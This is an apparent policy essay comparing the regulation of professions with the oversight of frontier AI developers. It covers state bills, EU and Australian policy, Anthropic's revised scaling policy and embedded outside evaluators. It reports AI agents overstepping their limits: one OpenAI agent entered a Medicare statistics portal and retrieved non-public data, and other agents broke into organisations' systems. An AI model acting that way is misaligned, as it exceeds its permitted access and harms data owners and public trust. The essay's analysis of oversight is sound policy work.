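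Official reviews had only an indirect influence on these laws. Legislators introduced both California bills in February 2025, a month before the working group released its draft. The group then endorsed third-party evaluation, which gave the bills' sponsors a respectable source to cite, but it did not propose either scheme. In Illinois, no official review of frontier developers seems to have preceded SB 315. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that Illinois and New York were already considering annual third-party audits. The Carnegie report is probably right that SB 53 inspired the general framework in both states, but the idea of an audit was in circulation before the California review and remained in circulation after SB 53 left it out.

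In February 2026 Wiener predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom has already moved some way toward SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. After the summer's incidents he signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports.

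### Delay in Europe and Britain

The European Union first focused on uses of AI rather than on frontier developers. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, who recommended the following year that rules should depend on the risk of each use. The AI Act of 2024 follows that approach. Apart from outright bans, its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit.

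Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Union has postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The official reason was that the technical standards companies need were late. A 2024 report to the Commission by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had also made delay easier to defend by blaming regulation for part of Europe's weak competitiveness. A year later he urged the Commission to pause the high-risk stage of the act, and it proposed the postponement two months after that.

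The act has therefore been enacted, but these duties have stalled before taking effect. The delay did not affect its separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and matter more to frontier developers. There is also a fair argument that companies cannot comply with unfinished standards. But a postponed rule has no users or case law, and in Patashnik's terms nobody has yet invested in it, so opponents have more than another year to ask for changes.

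Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but had not introduced a bill by December 2026. The official review it commissioned, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* by the technology investor Matt Clifford, was about growth. In January 2025 ministers said they would take forward all 50 of his recommendations, most of them on computing power, data and the use of AI in public services. These were easy to accept because the government already wanted to do most of what he recommended. No comparable review of frontier developers has given ministers a list of obligations to accept or refuse.

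### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Two months later a Senate committee endorsed the strongest version. The first of its 13 recommendations was a dedicated law covering the whole economy, according to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that the committee also wanted the law to treat general-purpose models as high-risk, so that their developers would face stricter testing and disclosure.

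A lower house committee then asked for mandatory guardrails on AI used in employment decisions. Unions welcomed its recommendations, but business groups immediately attacked the report. IDM's *AI in the Workplace* quotes one group calling the recommendations "unbalanced and impractical".

The government instead took the advice of the Productivity Commission, its own economic adviser, which in August 2025 recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws were enough. In the *National AI Plan* of December 2025, the government dropped the guardrails, relied on existing laws and set up an AI Safety Institute to advise on risks. The Senate committee's main recommendation had failed at the first of the five stages. As with British doctors and the Williams review, a later review let ministers drop an earlier commitment without having to argue against it.

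### The Medicare incident

Six months later, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The company recorded the incident in August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

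The government also handled the breach slowly. Staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it only after nine days, according to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month without hearing about the breach. Altman did not know either, according to OpenAI's evidence.

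A joint parliamentary committee was already studying AI, and on 6 October it questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who apologised. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he accepted that the government might never have discovered the breach if the company had not reported it, and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the committee that it had found no cases involving Australian government sites, although its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

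According to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches and acknowledged that telling the authorities was currently voluntary. They also had commercial reasons to support a reporting duty. It would cost them little and bind their competitors too, and both were waiting for clearance of large data centres in Australia where they would be the main customers. Kwon argued that companies should not have to invent the standard themselves, which is a good argument whatever his motives.

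On 12 October, before the committee's final report, its Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, recommending independent safety audits and clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. On 10 November he announced mandatory standards for frontier developers and a new regulator to enforce them, and accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies.

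HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law, which explains part of the urgency. The federal police gave a narrower reason for not investigating: nobody had formally reported a crime. The word "accepted" may also overstate the government's commitment to the review's best-known idea, an offence of failing to prevent an AI model from breaking the law. The government has promised only that departments and the police will consider options.

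The committee's final report made 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 2 December, describes evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. The committee also wants to limit how regulators can use information that companies must report to certain authorities. Regulators could not fine a company based on its own report, but they could investigate independently and fine it for what they found. This weakens deterrence somewhat but encourages companies to be candid, which is sensible when, as in June, only the company knows that anything has happened.

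Another recommendation is a standing parliamentary committee on AI, which would provide the follow-up that British inquiries usually lack. None of this is law yet. In October the government hoped to introduce a bill by the end of the year, while a November article in Information Age puts the legislation in 2027.

Within five months, an incident in which nobody was physically hurt had partly revived a policy that two parliamentary committees had failed to save. Kingdon's account fits the change well, since the proposals already existed and a breach of a trusted public service gave ministers a reason to take them up. The new plan covers frontier developers, but ministers have not brought back the 2024 proposals for high-risk uses of AI across the economy.

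### The White House accord

No official review preceded the American federal response either. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that month that the accord also provides for an external auditor and a board committee.

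The accord calls for an external auditor, which SB 53 does not require. But no law obliges the companies to appoint one, publish the findings or act on them, and nobody can penalise a company that withdraws. The accord therefore resembles Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, in its early years, when it was not enforced. It may do better, because six companies under public scrutiny are easier to watch than a whole industry. But a change of president or in the companies' commercial fortunes could end it without a vote.

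Trump also issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. An order alone cannot repeal a state's law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California's emergency office can let developers comply with a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own if the federal standard is at least as strict. A weaker federal law that displaced the state's would end SB 53 in practice, even if California never repealed it.

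## How far do the lessons from the professions apply to AI developers?

Frontier AI developers are more like the largest audit firms than like engineers or doctors. They are a handful of big companies that know far more about their work than any government does, and they write many of the standards outsiders use to judge them. But a profession has a body that can impose a rule on all its members. AI developers have nothing similar, so one that adopts a strict rule may fall behind competitors that don't. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping its pledge to stop development if it could not make its models safe enough.

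### Where the comparison holds

Most reforms of the professions worked through individual practitioners, whom a regulator can register, discipline and bar from practice. AI development has no register or licence, and researchers have not agreed on standards of practice that a disciplinary committee could apply. It is also executives who decide whether to train or release a model, and they might not be on an engineers' register even if one existed.

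The work also changes faster. An official review can take from several months to several years. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of how much its models increase biological risks, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish (Anthropic, 2026). A review that recommended a particular test would probably be out of date before a legislature acted on it.

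Oversight is easier with only a few developers, because a supervisor could inspect each of them every year, as the American audit board does with the largest audit firms. But frontier work may spread to more companies, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that Britain's state testing body, the AISI, may then lack the expertise to cover it.

In other respects, AI developers closely resemble the professions. Governments depend on them for information, as they do on doctors and auditors. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. Independent advice is also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on developers, notes that many of the experts hold shares in the companies.

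Developers also write their own standards. Since Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research centre GovAI. Those frameworks helped shape SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code for general-purpose models. Ontario's engineers likewise wrote the training rule that is now legally enforced against them.

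### What developers' own rules have been worth

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of conditional promises. If a model gained a defined ability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If the company could not do so in time, it would pause development and release.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. According to Anthropic, it pushed staff to build better filters against dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and the company introduced the stricter level of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic also checked its own compliance and found lapses in 2024, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval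 between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. The longer interval may have been the right decision, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

The third version, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. In a press statement reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

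The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay its most capable models, if necessary, only when it has a clear lead over every competitor or strong evidence that all its competitors have convincing safety measures. Anthropic rewrote the policy with a different situation in mind, in which a careless competitor is close behind. The policy does not require a delay in that case, although the company remains free to pause.

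The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise it would break. They also valued the new risk reports, in which the company explains every three to six months why it considers it acceptable to continue. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought Anthropic had largely given up hard commitments and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

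They disagree more about Anthropic's candour than about how far the policy binds it. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and its board can change the policy. The board changed it four more times by 8 July, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The rules were useful while they placed a reasonable burden on the company, and Anthropic replaced the most demanding one before it had to comply with it.

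An independent study of an earlier set of promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. These included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

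A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Most commitments did not oblige anyone to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some commitments also suited some companies badly, because not every signatory mainly develops models. The study found that the public could verify about half of what the companies had promised. A professional regulator that found so little evidence of compliance could open an investigation, but the White House had created no way to monitor these promises.

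### Four proposals and their precedents

Several writers and companies want to borrow from the professions to add what voluntary rules lack. Each proposal has a precedent that weakened at a different point.

| Proposal | Closest precedent | Stage at which the precedent weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Private regulators under a public supervisor | British Columbia's superintendent | Enactment, when the bill left out appeals to the court |
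| Licensed independent auditors | The American audit board and Kingman's British version | Survival in the United States, enactment in Britain |
| Evaluators inside companies | The FRC's oversight of actuaries by agreement | Enforcement, because the FRC had no power to compel |
| Duties on individual engineers | Ontario's mandatory training | Enactment, which the engineers' council delayed |

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government license private bodies to write standards for frontier developers and to test and monitor their models. The government would review the licences periodically but impose few rules on how the bodies worked, so that they could compete to find better methods, including methods that use AI. The proposal draws heavily on *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder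 of Anthropic. The original version of SB 813, a California bill, would have set up a similar system in the state.

The English Legal Services Board shows that a public body supervising other regulators can last. But if AI developers could choose their regulator, a lenient one would attract more of them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. The government would have to detect this leniency when it reviewed regulators' licences. Without smaller powers, such as the right to challenge one lenient decision, it could only revoke a licence or do nothing, and revoking one might leave a developer without a regulator. British Columbia's legislature left out such smaller powers.

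*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a new profession of auditors, who would work for nonprofits or businesses under outside oversight. They would follow independence rules like those the American audit board applies. Because there are few experts and many own shares in the developers, the paper would let auditors use other safeguards if they justify and disclose them.

The comparison with company audit is weak because AI auditors would depend more on each client's fees. An American audit firm that loses a client can look for another among thousands of listed companies, but an AI auditor might have only five or six possible clients, and displeasing one could cost it much of its income. A compulsory levy on developers, with a public body choosing the auditors, would reduce this pressure but not remove it. The American audit board is also funded by a levy, and the SEC still cut its budget.

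Amodei went further in June 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as the American aviation regulator does with aircraft. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The aviation comparison is limited because engineers broadly agree on how to test a wing, while Anthropic admits that it cannot always tell whether its own models have crossed a threshold. Amodei regards the $500 million revenue threshold in laws such as SB 53 as protection for smaller companies, but according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, startups dispute that it spares them the cost of complying.

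### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have moved fastest on the proposal that does not require legislation. Outside testers used to examine a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees so that they can also see how the company monitors its models.

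In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it.

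METR's reviews of Anthropic have already given the public some information. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's first risk report and expected the company to revise the public text. In November it reported on a deeper investigation of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main finding was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Under the February policy, crossing that threshold is one of the conditions for a compulsory outside review, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has done so.

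OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced assessments by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under agreed limits on access, which they are allowed to explain publicly. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord.

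The rule about employees matters because staff may already be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its policies on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, two of the three believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

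Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough or numerous enough. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter from evaluators who think that nobody with other significant business with a developer should assess it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and says that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

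Bank examiners also have the advantage that the law puts them inside the banks. METR and Apollo work inside AI developers by agreement, much as the FRC oversaw the actuaries. METR has moved far more quickly than the FRC did, but a developer could end the agreement or narrow the access if a finding threatened a release. Voluntary access could also make a law less likely, as the FRC's interim improvements may have done with the British audit bill.

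### Duties for individual engineers

Proposals for individual duties mostly concern people who use AI, not those who build the models. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that engineers remain responsible for the code AI writes, including its security flaws. It calls for clear limits of liability, records of what AI agents decided and mandatory training. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) argues that AI tools cannot be moral or legal agents, so the engineer must answer for the objectives and assumptions as well as the final result. It asks Brazil's engineering councils to help turn this responsibility into guidelines and codes of conduct.

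*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues, by contrast, that a licence certifies its holder has scarce human judgement, and that if AI makes such judgement plentiful, it is no longer clear what the licence guarantees. The paper suggests alternatives, including making professionals strictly liable for any AI output they sign and certifying the process people and AI use to produce the work.

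Imposing such duties on the people who build frontier models would run into the difficulty that Casey found among foresters, because a disciplinary committee would have no power over the company's deadlines or its decision to release. Hundreds of people may contribute to a model, and there may be none whose actions a committee would call misconduct. Ontario's experience points to a further practical problem. A new register would need a council, and engineers elected by other engineers may be slow to impose duties on their colleagues.

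A duty to report danger looks more promising. New Zealand's chartered engineers have had one since 2016, and a similar duty would help AI researchers justify to their employers a decision to go to an outside evaluator. However, a whistleblower law could protect the same researchers without a professional register, and legislators could widen SB 53's narrow protection more easily than they could create a profession.

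### Would a law come too early or too late?

Opponents of early legislation argue that it would lock in immature standards. Anthropic's experience supports this argument. In 2023 the company left its higher levels of safeguards largely undefined, expecting to fill them in later, and by 2026 it considered lists of required controls "overly rigid". If a legislature had enacted the first version, developers might now have to obey thresholds that nobody can measure reliably. Williams and Freund also think the industry should not settle on one approach too early. In British medicine, the GMC faced a similar problem when it had to wait a long time for the freedom to change its own rules.

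But a law need not contain the technical standards. Congress let the American audit board write its own standards, so the board could replace its first one on internal controls without a new act. A law on AI could settle who may enter a company, what it must report, who chooses its auditors and who can overrule it, and leave the tests to a body that can revise them. Those rules would go out of date much more slowly than the tests.

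Waiting also gives developers time to become indispensable, as the engineering institutions had by the time Joseph wanted a new register. Developers now choose their evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may publish, and legislation has been modeled on the developers' own frameworks. A later regulator would probably have to start from those frameworks.

Anthropic has asked for outside control. In early 2025 it wanted governments to enforce transparency about developers' safety plans. In the February 2026 policy that ended its pledge to pause, it concluded that the best arrangement was probably for third parties to judge whether every frontier developer's case for safety was adequate. The company has an interest in rules that bind its competitors, but its argument about competition also explains why a voluntary rule is likely to fail when it becomes expensive.

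Amodei's proposed power to block a model is harder to settle. A regulator would sometimes have to decide whether to use it when tests had proved the model neither safe nor dangerous. Anthropic says this uncertainty already exists with biological risks. Blocking the model could needlessly delay useful medicine, and releasing it could help someone make a weapon. Better tests would make the decision easier, but the company that built the model makes it until a law gives that power to someone else.
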